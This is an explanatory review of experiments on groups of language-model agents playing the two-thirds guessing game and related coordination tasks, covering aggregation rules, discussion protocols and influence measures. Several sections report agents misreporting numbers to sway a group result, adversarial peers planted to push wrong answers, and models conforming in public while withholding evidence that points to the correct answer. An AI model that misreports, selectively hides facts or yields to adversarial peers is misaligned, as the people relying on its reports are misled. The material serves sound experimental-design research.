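The five models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested in 2025 chose much lower numbers than people did. Nagel's students averaged 36.7, while the models' averages in the same game ranged from 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini. The models' choices also varied with their opponents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, averaged 23.3 against first-year economics students and 7.4 against people at game theory conferences. Size made a big difference among the older Llama models. The 1-billion-parameter version averaged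 53, no better than random guessing, and the 405-billion-parameter version averaged 17.7.

None of the five models recognized that 0 can never lose in the two-player game. Alekseenko and colleagues collected 500 of the models' explanations for this game, and GPT-4o classified none of them as making this argument. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.88 against conference audiences, so it must often have chosen 0 without explaining why it was safe.

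For a contest between groups of agents, the most important result may be that many models change their number depending on the opponent. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) asked 28 models to play against humans, against other AI models, and against "AI models like you". In 21 of the 28, the number clearly depended on the opponent. Their typical number was 20 against humans, close to the target of about 24.5 in Nagel's experiment, and 0 against either kind of AI. The other seven were mostly older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which chose 50 against every opponent, and GPT-4.1 nano, which always chose 0.

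Kim interprets this as self-awareness, partly because models chose slightly lower numbers against AIs "like you" than against other AIs. That difference is weak evidence, since 13 of the 21 models had the same median number for both and the average gap was only 1.15. The models may instead be predicting that an AI will give the textbook answer.

Pan and colleagues didn't tell the agents in their prompt who the players were. If an experimenter repeated their contest with models like Kim's and described the rivals as AIs, many agents would probably name 0 in the first round. All the groups could then tie immediately, and the experimenter would learn nothing about how members come to agree. Experimenters should tell the agents who their rivals are and include some rivals known to choose higher numbers.

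Huang and colleagues found such rivals in records of real people playing the two-thirds game online. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17% of their games. Claude Opus 5 won 16%, GPT-5.6 Sol 10% and GPT-5.4 8%. They treat 17% as a sign that the task is still hard, but whether 17% is a low score depends on how many players were in each game. Among 20 equally good players, each would win about 5% of the time, and among four, each would win 25%.

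The comparison between models is more informative, and newer models did not reliably win more. GPT-4.1 won about twice as many games as the newer GPT-5.4, even though it answered 78.4% of the questions from an economics olympiad correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 95.6%. GPT-5.4 may have assumed that its human opponents would reason further than they did, and so chosen numbers that were too low. Checking this would require a record of whether each number was above or below the target, which a win rate doesn't include.

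A model's skill at this game is also a poor predictor of how it will treat its teammates. Affonso scored each of the 25 models on strategic depth, using games that included the two-thirds game, and the highest score was only 1.7 times the lowest. In the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can always gain by betraying its partner, the rate of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, a 48-fold difference. Two models that submit almost the same number could therefore behave very differently when helping the group lowers their own payoff.

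## Choosing the rule that turns members' views into one number

One agent could barely move the mean in Pan and colleagues' groups of 500, but in a group of three it can move the mean by up to 33. The combining rule therefore affects both what the group submits and what its members have reason to say.

Suppose three members want their group to submit 10, 30 and 40 respectively. They could easily differ this much in the extraction game against rivals who always name 20, if the first member puts the rivals' points first, the second values them at half its own group's, and the third ignores them. The table shows the result under five rules if all three report honestly, and what they could gain by misreporting.

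| Rule | Group number | Who controls it | Gain from misreporting | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 26.7 | All members equally | A result closer to one's own ideal | The result is a compromise |
| Median | 30 | The member in the middle | None, under a condition explained below | The middle number wins |
| Unanimity | None until all agree | Anyone can block | A better deal for a member who seems stubborn | A fallback applies |
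| Leader | The leader's choice | The leader | None for the leader, but advisers may sway the leader | The leader decides |
| Random draw | 10, 30 or 40 | Chance | None | One member gets its way by luck |

### Why members exaggerate under the mean

The member who wants 40 can get it by reporting 80, because 10, 30 and 80 average 40. In a group of three, a member can get their ideal number by reporting three times that number minus the sum of the other two reports, which here is 120 − 40 = 80.

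The other members can exaggerate too. Renault and Trannoy (2003) showed in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* that if everyone knows what the others want, nearly everyone in equilibrium reports one end of the scale or the other. In the example, the reports are 0, 0 and 100, and the group number is 33.3. The member who wants 30 would like a lower result but can't report less than 0, and the member who wants 40 would like a higher one but can't report more than 100. The group looks split between the two extremes, although the members' real wishes lie within 30 of each other.

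Narrowing the range of permitted reports limits the damage. Renault and Trannoy also analyse a cap on reports. By their formula, with a cap of 50, the reports here would be 0, 40 and 50, and the group number would be 30.

People quickly learn to exaggerate when the rule is the mean. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), 120 people in groups of five divided a budget among three projects. Each participant earned more the closer the result came to an ideal division assigned by the experimenters. Under the mean, when participants knew only their own ideal, 21% of reports were honest in the first round and 2% in the fifth, excluding the one role in which honesty was the best strategy. Language models may behave differently, which is easy to test by assigning three agents the ideals 10, 30 and 40 and comparing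 their reports under the mean and the median.

### Moulin's result on the median

If the group submits the median, the member that wants 40 gains nothing by reporting 80, because 30 is still the middle number. It can move the median only by reporting less than 30, which makes the result worse for it. Similarly, the member that wants 10 can only raise the median, and the member that wants 30 already gets the number it wants.

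In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), Hervé Moulin showed that this advantage is almost unique to the median. He looked for rules that treat all members alike, never reward misreporting, and never pick a number when another would suit everyone better. He proved that every such rule adds some fixed numbers to the list of members' numbers, always fewer than there are members, and takes the median of the combined list.

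With three members, the experimenter can add two fixed numbers to the members' reports before taking the median. Adding 0 and 100 changes nothing, because they cancel out. If both are 0, the group submits its lowest report, and if both are 100, it submits its highest. The experimenter can therefore make a group more cautious or bolder without giving anyone a reason to lie.

If the fixed numbers are 33.3 and 66.7, the five numbers in the example are 10, 30, 33.3, 40 and 66.7, and their median is 33.3. Exaggeration under the mean led to the same result, and Renault and Trannoy prove that such exaggeration always leads to a median of this kind. An experimenter who wants that result can use this median to get it from honest reports. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) shows that a median with evenly spaced fixed numbers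 is the only rule that never rewards misreporting and is also proportional, meaning that if one member in three reports 100 and the others report 0, the result is 33.3.

Moulin's result depends on members having single-peaked preferences. This means that each member has one ideal number and, on either side of it, likes numbers less the further away they are. The decline can be steeper on one side, so a member whose ideal is 30 may prefer 10 to 40. The extraction game meets this condition when the rivals' numbers are known, because a member's satisfaction rises up to its ideal number and falls after it.

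Even then, the median doesn't guarantee honest reports. If all three members report 70, no single member can change the result, even if all of them would prefer 40. And a member who isn't in the middle can often misreport without changing the result. In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, only 19% of reports were honest under a version of the median that scaled the three amounts to fit the budget. This version sometimes rewards misreporting, but the participants who could have benefited from that never found out how. About 60% of all reports would have given the participant the best possible result if the rest of the group had been honest. Some participants later wrote that they had misreported to irritate the others. An agent's report under the median therefore can't be used in place of its private number.

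Participants' average payoff per round was still about 18% higher under the median than under the mean, even though the two rules should have led to the same divisions if everyone had played the equilibrium that Puppe and Rollmann considered most likely.

### Unanimity, a leader or a random draw

Unanimity is the only one of the five rules that requires all members to agree on a number, so it needs a fallback in case they don't. The fallback can determine which member has the most bargaining power. Suppose each member cares only about how far the result is from its ideal. If the group submits 0 when talks fail, the member who wants 10 will reject anything above 20, so the other two must accept 20 or less to reach an agreement. If the fallback is 50, the member who wants 40 will accept only a number from 30 to 50.

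A member can also gain by misleading the others about what it would accept. With a fallback of 50, the member that wants 40 can claim that its ideal is 45. If the others believe it, they will expect it to reject anything below 40, and it may get 40. An experimenter can weaken the veto by letting two thirds of the members vote to end the discussion, but then the group's number no longer shows that everybody agreed.

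A leader has no reason to misreport, since the group submits whatever number the leader picks. The advisers do have a reason if they expect the leader to average their suggestions, because their incentives are then the same as under the mean. Leader control also has a theoretical advantage, based on a classic theorem that Jennings and colleagues restate. If members' preferences can take any form, and a rule doesn't involve chance and can produce any of the available options, then it never rewards misreporting only if the same member always decides.

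A random draw, which Wang and colleagues used with pairs, avoids this limit by involving chance. A member's number matters only if the computer draws it as the group number, so the member should report its ideal number. The disadvantage is noise. In the example, the draw gives 26.7 on average, the same as the mean of honest reports, but any one round gives 10, 30 or 40. The experimenter therefore needs more rounds to measure the group's performance, and a sensible group can lose a contest because the draw picked its one confused member.

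### When members share a prize

In the plain two-thirds game, members who share a fixed prize equally have the same goal, which is for their group to win. If they name 10, 30 and 40, they disagree only about what the other groups will do. Misreporting is then less of a concern, but it can still happen. If the group submits the mean, a member who is sure that 40 is right and ignores what its teammates know will report 80 to bring the mean to 40 and help the group win.

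Moulin's condition can also fail here. Suppose a member believes that the two rival groups will submit either 60 and 40 or 5 and 0. Its group wins with any number between 8 and 40 in the first case, and between 0 and 4 in the second. The member therefore prefers both 3 and 20 to 6, which loses in both cases, so its preferences have two peaks.

The main question is now which rule gives the better estimate. The mean uses all the members' forecasts and does better when their errors are independent and moderate. With three forecasts whose errors follow a bell curve, the median's squared error is on average about 35% larger than the mean's. But the median does better when one member is badly wrong. If one member names 51 by mistake, as one of Pan and colleagues' agents did, and its two teammates name 12 and 13, the mean is 25.3 and the median is 13.

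Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, compares the mean and the median when members have different private information, share only some interests and may misreport. If the members' information is spread evenly over its range, the mean gives the better result for groups of any size, as long as the designer chooses well which reports to allow. This is another reason to restrict the range when using the mean. Neither rule can correct an error that all members share, and copies of one model are likely to share many errors.

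An experimenter who saves every member's final number can later calculate what the other rules would have produced. The comparison is approximate, because agents might report different numbers if they know the group will submit the median rather than the mean.

### How easily wrong advice sways a leader

When a leader chooses the group's number, the result depends on how well that one agent judges what the others tell it. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested this with multiple-choice questions with known answers. The groups did not compete or choose a number. A representative agent read five peers' answers and reasons, then gave the final answer. The researchers had told some of the peers, the adversaries, to argue for the same wrong option.

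The representatives ran on Qwen2.5 (in versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters), Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of them small or several generations old by now. Most coped well with one or two adversaries and much worse with three, when the adversaries became the majority. These are the percentages of correct answers on social science questions with ten options, in tests where the peers ran on the same model as the representative:

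| Adversaries among the five peers | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 61.5 |
| 2 | 73.5 | 57.0 |
| 3 | 66.0 | 36.0 |
| 4 | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 41.5 | 0.5 |

o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was also vulnerable. On one set of questions about race and ethnicity, its accuracy fell from 98.6% with two adversaries to 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five.

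More capable adversaries generally did more harm. When a Qwen2.5 7B representative faced three adversaries on a broad set of exam questions, it answered 29.9% correctly if the adversaries also ran on Qwen2.5 7B and 22.6% if they ran on Qwen2.5 14B. GPT-4o adversaries did less harm than Qwen2.5 14B ones, with the representative answering 25.2% correctly. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents find arguments from their own model family more persuasive. If so, a group of related models could be especially bad at catching one another's mistakes.

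Longer arguments also lowered accuracy, but mainly on one kind of question. When a single adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on questions about gender whose answer was in the text fell from 81.4% to 71.9%. On the exam questions, it fell by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, depending on the subject.

Part of the effect may come from the prompt. The representative's instructions were to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", with no warning that some of them might be lying, so an agent that followed the majority was doing roughly what it had been told to do.

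The leader also looks better when compared with the alternatives. Ko and colleagues didn't test voting, but if three of five peers always choose the same wrong option, a majority vote is always wrong. GPT-4o still got 66% right as the leader of such a group. A median has the same weakness, because if three of five members name 80, the median is 80 whatever the other two say.

### Equal groups and groups with a leader

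Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, compared taking the median answer with taking a leader's answer. They simulated 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with a leader and advisers from an earlier experiment on people. One GPT-4o agent played each person, with a character based on survey answers. The agents discussed foreign-policy problems and then answered privately. The group's decision was the median answer in groups of equals and the leader's answer in the others. The groups chose policies or gave ratings, and they did not compete with other groups.

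Each of the three tasks tested whether a change in the description altered the decision. In one, the groups chose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving them all. The description presented the outcomes as either lives saved or lives lost. Three tasks and two kinds of group gave six comparisons between agents and people. The change shifted people's and agents' decisions in the same direction in five of the six. In four, the results also fell into the same category: a clear increase, a clear decrease or no clear effect.

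That is encouraging but not strong evidence, since coin flips would match at least five of the six directions about 11% of the time. The effect size also differed significantly between people and agents in three of the six comparisons.

In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, the agents rarely changed their positions. In one group of five equals, four agents preferred to save 200 people for certain and one preferred the gamble. All five kept their original answers after seven rounds of discussion, so the outcome depended on the rule. The median of those answers is the safe option, a leader who liked risk would have chosen the gamble, and a unanimity rule would have produced no decision. In a group with a leader, the advisers doubted a trade proposal from China and spent many rounds adding safeguards, but the leader ended up supporting the proposal more strongly than any of them,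 in line with its original view.

The prompts may have caused much of this stubbornness, because they told agents to "stay in character" and to remain consistent with their earlier messages. The agents disagreed more than people did about the gamble, but less than people did on the other two tasks.

GPT-4o was thus easy to sway as the representative in Ko and colleagues' study but hard to sway as the leader in Zhu and colleagues' study. Both the tasks and the instructions differed. One task had correct answers, while the other called for opinions. One prompt asked the agent to draw a conclusion from what others had said, while the other gave it a personality to maintain. An experimenter who compares a leader with a median should therefore try several descriptions of the leader's job before attributing the result to the rule.

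## Running the discussion and measuring what it changes

A group's final number doesn't show what the discussion changed. If three members end on 22, all of them may have started there, or two may have copied the third. GPT-4o agents changed their positions easily in Ko and colleagues' groups but rarely in Zhu and colleagues', so the experimenter can't assume either explanation and has to record each member's choice before and after the messages.

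### The order of the steps

Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, devised a procedure for teams of two people, and Wang and colleagues replicated it in August 2026 with their 72 players. Adapted to a group of agents, it has five steps:

1. Each member privately names a number.
2. Each member writes one message that proposes the number and gives reasons for it.
3. The experimenter delivers all the messages at once.
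4. Each member privately names a second number.
5. The combining rule produces the group number.

Members read each other's messages only after everyone has chosen a first number and written a message, so each first number reflects only that member's own reasoning. The message also has to be written before any reading, because an agent that has read a good argument can repeat it as its own. Penczynski (2016), in *Persuasion*, points out that longer chats reveal the arguments that shape a decision but make it hard to track how each person's position changes. With a single exchange, the experimenter knows exactly what each player had read before changing their number.

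In the human experiments, the computer picks one of the two players' final decisions at random as the group's number, so each final decision serves as both the player's second private number and a possible group number. The random draw gives players no reason to misreport. If the group's number is instead the mean of the members' numbers, members may exaggerate, so the experimenter should ask for the second private number separately from the number used to calculate the mean.

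The random draw also gives players a reason to explain themselves. Half the time the partner's decision determines what both earn, and the instructions tell each player that the message "is your only chance to convince your partner". The winning team in Wang and colleagues' experiment got $25 and split it equally, so players had nothing to gain by misleading a partner. Agents don't earn money, so their prompt has to say that teammates will read the message and may act on it.

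Players first practised by guessing the year of a historical event, which taught them the messaging system without hinting at how to play. Prompts for agents often include a sample message, which should also be about something unrelated to the game, such as the date of a battle. A sample that reasons from 50 to 33 would show agents how to play.

Experiments with agents need two further precautions. The first is to ask for each agent's private number in a separate call to the model and hide the answer from its teammates. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* because a model asked for its public and private answers in one reply tends to make the private one match the public one.

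The experimenter should also check how much an agent's number changes by chance. A model may answer 30 the first time and 26 the second without having read anything in between, so some agents should go through all the steps without receiving a message. The experimenter can restart the same agent from the same point several times, giving one copy the teammate's full message, another only the number, and a third nothing. This comparison is impossible with people, because a person would remember the earlier messages.

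### Coding the reasons

Wang and colleagues had two research assistants code the messages from the two-thirds game. The assistants first read the messages without the separately recorded numbers. For each message, they noted the lowest level of reasoning that it clearly showed and any assumption about what non-strategic players would choose. They then saw the suggested numbers and noted the highest level that the message and the number could support, whether the writer had identified 0 as the equilibrium, and whether the writer had ruled out numbers that were too high. Each assistant worked alone before the two met to settle disagreements, and they left a field blank if the message was unclear or they couldn't agree.

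Withholding the numbers at first prevents a common mistake. Someone who knows that a player suggested 22 can easily read two steps of reasoning into a vague message.

In the coding instructions' examples, "My favorite number is 74" is level 0 because the writer isn't responding to anyone. A writer who expects the others to choose about 50 to 55, and therefore proposes 35, is at level 1. One who expects everybody to make that calculation and choose 40, and therefore proposes two thirds of 40, is at level 2.

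The assistants classified 11 of the 72 players (15%) as level 0 in both stages, compared with 17 of 84 in the original experiment. Those 11 players' suggestions ranged from 1 to 100. The player who suggested 1 would have seemed to be among the deepest reasoners if judged by the number alone.

No message clearly showed more than two steps of reasoning. The two stages gave the same level for only 28 of the 72 players, and another 16 were clearly at level 1 but might have been at level 2. This imprecision reflects the limited information in short messages. The coding itself seems reliable. When Penczynski had eight assistants code the original messages, at least six agreed on the lowest level for 90% of the messages.

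A language model could do this coding for agents' messages, with a person checking a sample. The messages usually contain the proposed number, so the experimenter should delete it for the first stage. It is harder to tell reasoning from recall, because a message that goes from 50 to 33 to 22 would count as level 2 even if the agent had only recalled the sequence. This is another reason to change the multiplier and the highest number allowed.

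### How far a member moves

Penczynski measured influence in the original data by dividing a player's change by the initial gap to the partner:

influence = (second number − first number) / (partner's first number − first number)

A member who starts at 40, hears 20 from a partner and ends at 25 has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the partner's number, a score of 75%. A member scores 0% for ignoring the partner, 100% for adopting the partner's number, and below zero for moving away from it.

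Influence within a team can be lopsided. In one team, a player suggested 77, admitted having no logic for it and offered to take advice. The partner suggested 23, arguing that other people would probably choose numbers below 50. The first player then switched to 27, moving 93% of the way to the partner's suggestion, while the partner moved from 23 to 25, only 4% of the way to 77.

The same pattern appeared across the 84 players. Of the 42 whose partner named a lower number, 32 moved down and none moved up, while only 21 of the 42 whose partner named a higher number moved up. The messages help explain the difference. Of the 22 players whose partner named a lower number and also reasoned further, 19 moved towards that partner, compared with only 9 of the 22 whose partner named a higher number and reasoned less far.

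The average number therefore fell during the exchange, from 43.93 to 39.73. In the replication, it fell from 36.56 to 31.36. Wang and colleagues attribute their players' lower starting average to a difference between the two groups of students. That starting average almost exactly matches the average in Nagel's classroom.

The measure can give extreme scores when the initial gap is small. If two members name 30 and 31, and the first then changes to 25, the score is −500%. Experimenters should set a minimum gap in advance and report the median score.

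Larger groups cause a different problem. Suppose a member at 29 receives proposals of 10 and 50 from two teammates and switches to 10. The teammates' average is 30, so the move measured against that average is −1,900%, even though the member has fully adopted one teammate's number. Measuring the move towards each teammate separately is better, and rerunning the agent with one message removed at a time can show which messages mattered.

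### Why movement isn't improvement

Penczynski's teams also answered trivia questions, including one about the year Copernicus was born. One student suggested 1456 and the partner suggested 1630, reasoning that most of Copernicus's work dated from the 1650s and 1660s. The first student adopted 1630, which gives an influence score of 100%. Copernicus was born in 1473, so the student's error grew from 17 years to 157. The paper gives the answer as 1543, which is the year he died.

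The same can happen in the two-thirds game. If a group submits 40 against rivals who submit 45 and 90, the target is 38.9 and the group wins. If discussion lowers the group's number to 25, the target is 35.6 and the rival at 45 wins. Of the 55 players in Penczynski's data who changed their number after reading their partner's message, 33 ended closer to the number that won their session and 22 ended further away.

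A lower average after discussion doesn't prove that the players improved, because the target falls with the average. In the replication, the target was about 24 based on the players' first numbers and about 21 based on their final ones. A player who suggested 24 at the start was almost exactly right given the others' first numbers, but would have been about 3 too high after the discussion.

But moving towards a weak argument can be sensible. A teammate who picks 77 for no reason is evidence that some rivals will do the same, so the player who went from 23 to 25 may have been learning about the competition. Penczynski found some support for this among players who had reasoned further than their partner. They typically moved about 20% of the way towards their partner's number if the two had started with very different assumptions about non-strategic players, and not at all if their assumptions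 were similar.

The experimenter can test whether the discussion improved an agent's judgement by scoring its first and second numbers against the same fixed rivals. To test whether the reasons mattered, the experimenter can send the same number with a good argument, a bad argument or none. An agent that moves equally far in all three cases is responding only to the number. People seem to want reasons, since 10 of the 14 players who received a message of fewer than 40 characters didn't change their number.

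### Human groups against individuals

The best evidence that talking helps in this game comes from Kocher and Sutter. Their groups, which discussed their choices face to face, learned faster than individuals and beat them in direct competition. The groups' choices also varied less. The groups had no advantage at the start, so a one-round test would not have shown the benefit of talking. A contest among groups alone would not have shown it either, because some group always wins. An experiment with agents should therefore run for several rounds and include single agents as competitors.

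Group size also matters. Sutter (2004), in *Are four heads better than two*, found that teams of four significantly outperformed both pairs and individuals, while pairs did no better than individuals. This need not conflict with the drop in numbers within Penczynski's pairs, because a lower number doesn't necessarily win.

A larger group is also more likely to include someone who reasons well. Suppose one person in five can find a good number and always persuades the rest. A pair then has a 36% chance of including such a person, and a team of four has a 59% chance. Four copies of one model benefit less, since they tend to find or miss the same things. They probably need different prompts, models or information for discussion to help them.

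### When each member holds different facts

Psychologists have long studied groups whose members each know something the others don't. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts this setup into 65 tasks for language models. The groups choose among a few options, and they neither compete nor submit a number. All members read shared facts that favour a wrong option. Each also gets at least one private fact, and only the private facts together reveal the right option. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

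In one task, four agents must choose a place of refuge. They all know that West City has well-stocked hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town has a shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway up North Hill.

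Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show how current ones would do. People also struggle with such tasks. On three of them, people were right 12.5% of the time before discussion, 38.5% after it, and 60.4% if they had all the facts from the start.

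The agents' main problem was sharing the facts they had. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Only instructing the agents to share all information helped less, raising the same model's accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to 46.7%.

A lightly structured discussion worked almost as well as forced disclosure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. With this structure, GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% on the 18 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 17.3% to 72.7%.

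Longer discussions and larger groups did not consistently improve accuracy. GPT-4.1 got 10.8% right after 5 rounds of discussion, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20, although the margins of error are wide. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than 1 point in groups of seven. Groups of six still gained 20 points, so the benefit did not fall steadily with group size, and each of the larger sizes was tested on only five tasks.

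Telling one of the four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Assigning a dissenter to keep the discussion lively may therefore change the result a great deal.

### When members keep quiet about disagreeing

An agent may also disagree with its group without saying so. Mansuri and colleagues studied this in August and September 2026 with nine models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None is among the strongest current models. In their main task, five agents choose the better of two job candidates. The shared briefing favours the weaker candidate, but the agents' private notes together favour the stronger one. In each of three rounds, every agent makes a public recommendation and may reveal one of its notes, but it can't argue in its own words. It gives its private choice in a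 separate call.

The study centers on a threshold between teams that can recover from a wrong majority and teams that can't. Its model is a large team in which only a few members are right. When a right member sees that the majority disagrees, it states the majority's answer instead of its own with probability *c*. If it does, it also privately adopts that answer with probability *a*. The team therefore loses a share *ca* of its right members in each round.

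The remaining right members, a share of 1 − *c*, speak up. Their dissent leads some teammates to reconsider and switch to the right answer, but a speaker may also reconsider and switch to the wrong one. If γ is the net gain for each member who speaks up, the number of right members is multiplied in each round by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ

This is greater than 1, so that the right answer spreads, only if *c* is below γ / (γ + *a*). Suppose unanimous opposition always makes a member reconsider, and 80% of reconsiderations end on the right answer. Then γ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If *a* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 55%. When members hide their disagreement 40% of the time, the minority with the right answer grows by 16% per round, and when they hide it 70% of the time, it shrinks by 17%. If only half of reconsiderations end on the right answer, γ is 0 and the right answer can't spread,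 however often members speak up.

The experiments broadly fit this account. Discussion helped less the further a team's rate of hiding disagreement rose above that team's threshold. The same held on Li and colleagues' tasks and on a set of medical diagnoses, but not clearly on questions that required several documents to answer. Instructions had a large effect on how often agents hid disagreement. They hid it less when the prompt said that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", and more when it said that the team valued cohesion.

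"Hiding disagreement" is a misleading label for much of this behaviour. The count includes every agent that privately disagreed in the previous round and now states the majority's answer, even if new evidence has persuaded it. For the models that reason before answering, both the private answer and the visible evidence had moved to the majority's side in most of these rounds.

Mansuri and colleagues also used software to replace four models' public answers with their private ones, so that no disagreement could stay hidden. This helped only GPT-4o mini. The other three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private. Replacing public answers with the majority's answer nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion.

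The newer models instead tended to reveal notes that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right answer. They also adopted the majority's answer more readily when reasoning was on. Discussion helped more with reasoning off or turned down in all six models that allowed this. An agent that reasons better alone may therefore be a worse group member, at least in a format with no room for argument.

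Discussion helped these agents a lot on Li and colleagues' tasks, which most of the earlier groups had failed. Both the models and the prompt differed from the earlier tests. Agents learned from the new prompt that each of them held a private piece of information, and every reply had a line for sharing it. Some of the earlier failure may have come from the format of the conversation.

### Trying this in a contest of numbers

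These experiments with language models had no rival groups and no numbers to agree on, but an experimenter can divide information among the members of a group in the two-thirds game. Suppose a group of three plays against two computer programs, and everyone knows that both programs named 14 in the last round. Only one member learns that the first program will name 42 this round, and only another learns that the second will name 56. The third member learns nothing new.

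A member who expects no other changes can work out which number would hit the target. The three members get 16, 20 and 8 using the formula from the section on payoffs. If they share what they know, the answer is 28, which is higher than any of their first numbers. The mean of those numbers is 14.7 and the median is 16, so neither rule can make up for information that members don't share.

Here, the distance from 28 shows whether the members pooled their facts, while the influence score and winning do not. The member who starts at 16 hears 20 and 8, which average 14, and then correctly moves to 28, which gives an influence score of −600%. The group would beat these two programs even if it submitted 8.

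Hidden disagreement needs a new measure as well, because an agent can hide only part of its disagreement. If a member privately favours 15, its teammates' median is 30 and it publicly names 25, it has moved two thirds of the way towards them in public without changing its mind. The experimenter should measure this under a random draw, because under the mean an agent might adjust its public number to pull the result towards its own ideal rather than to fit in.

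The threshold doesn't carry over directly. When members name 12, 20 and 33, there is no majority to hide disagreement from, and a number can be nearly right, unlike a choice of job candidate. The derivation also assumes that each agent sees at least three teammates, so it doesn't cover groups of two or three.

It is still unknown whether agents in such a contest would follow the better argument, as most of Penczynski's students did, or the larger number of teammates. A simple test would show one agent four messages from teammates. In one version, one teammate argues for 22 in two clear steps and the other three name 50 without explanation. In the other, the three give reasons for 50 and the one names 22 without explanation. An agent that chooses 22 in the first version and 50 in the second is following the reasons. If it chooses 50 both times, it is following the majority, and if it chooses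 22 both times, it probably knew the game already.

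## Checking whether the group can agree at all

Under a unanimity rule, a group can't submit a number until all its members name the same one. Before giving members conflicting payoffs, an experimenter should check whether they can agree without them. Researchers have tested this with games in which agents have no stake in the result and only have to coordinate. These games test a skill that competing groups need, but none of them has rival groups, so they don't test how agents use that skill in competition.

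### Averaging, copying and waiting

In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 agents random numbers from 0 to 100 and asked them to reach a common one. In each round, every agent saw the others' current numbers, wrote a short explanation and chose its next number. The prompt didn't suggest a method. Most groups succeeded, and the agents behaved in four ways:

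- Most often, an agent moved to the average of everyone's numbers, sometimes leaving out its own.
- Some agents copied another agent's number.
- Some stayed put and expected the others to come to them.
- Some made mistakes. One agent wrongly believed that all the others were about to move to 81 and headed there itself, and the others gradually followed.

Copying fails if both agents in a pair do it. Agents at 20 and 80, for example, swap numbers every round and never agree. The same happens if each agent averages every number but its own, because in a pair that average is just the partner's number. Three agents using this averaging rule do converge. If they start at 20, 50 and 80, they move to 65, 50 and 35, then to 42.5, 50 and 57.5, and the gap between the highest and lowest numbers halves each round.

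A group can fail to agree if too many agents wait for the others to move. When the prompt told several agents in a group of ten to be stubborn, the group could split into clusters that refused to move. Ten agents told to be suggestible often agreed, because they moved to where most of the others already were.

Groups usually ended near the average of their starting numbers. Across 2,400 runs with two to eight agents, the final number varied less in larger groups, and Chen and colleagues suggest that more agents dampen individual errors. Averaging alone could produce a similar pattern, since the average of eight random numbers varies half as much as the average of two.

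### A game with a vote to stop

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) require valid agreement, which means that all honest members end on the same number and at least one of them started with it. A group that settles on an average therefore usually fails, because an average is usually a number that nobody started with. Without the second condition, a group could succeed without reading any messages if every copy of the model named 25.

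Their game runs as follows:

1. Each agent receives a random whole number from 0 to 50.
2. Each agent proposes a number to the whole group and gives a public reason for it. It can also keep private notes.
3. After reading all the proposals, each agent votes to stop or to continue.
4. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

The agents could agree almost at once if they all adopted the lowest number proposed in the first round, but they have no chance to settle on a rule beforehand. They are prompted to look at what most agents are proposing, which doesn't help at the start if all the numbers differ. With four random numbers, this happens 89% of the time.

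Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games in which every agent was honest, and only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The model made the largest difference, with Qwen3-14B groups reaching valid agreement in 67.4% of games and groups of the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts, and groups rarely stopped on an invalid result.

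The instructions may have caused some of those timeouts. At each vote, agents must judge whether the honest agents have agreed on "a valid initial value". But the summary they receive mainly covers the previous round, so by round ten an agent may have no record of the others' starting numbers. A group that has reached 25 by averaging might keep voting to continue, either because its members know that 25 is invalid or because they can't check. A rerun could list the starting numbers in every prompt and record the first round in which everyone named the same number.

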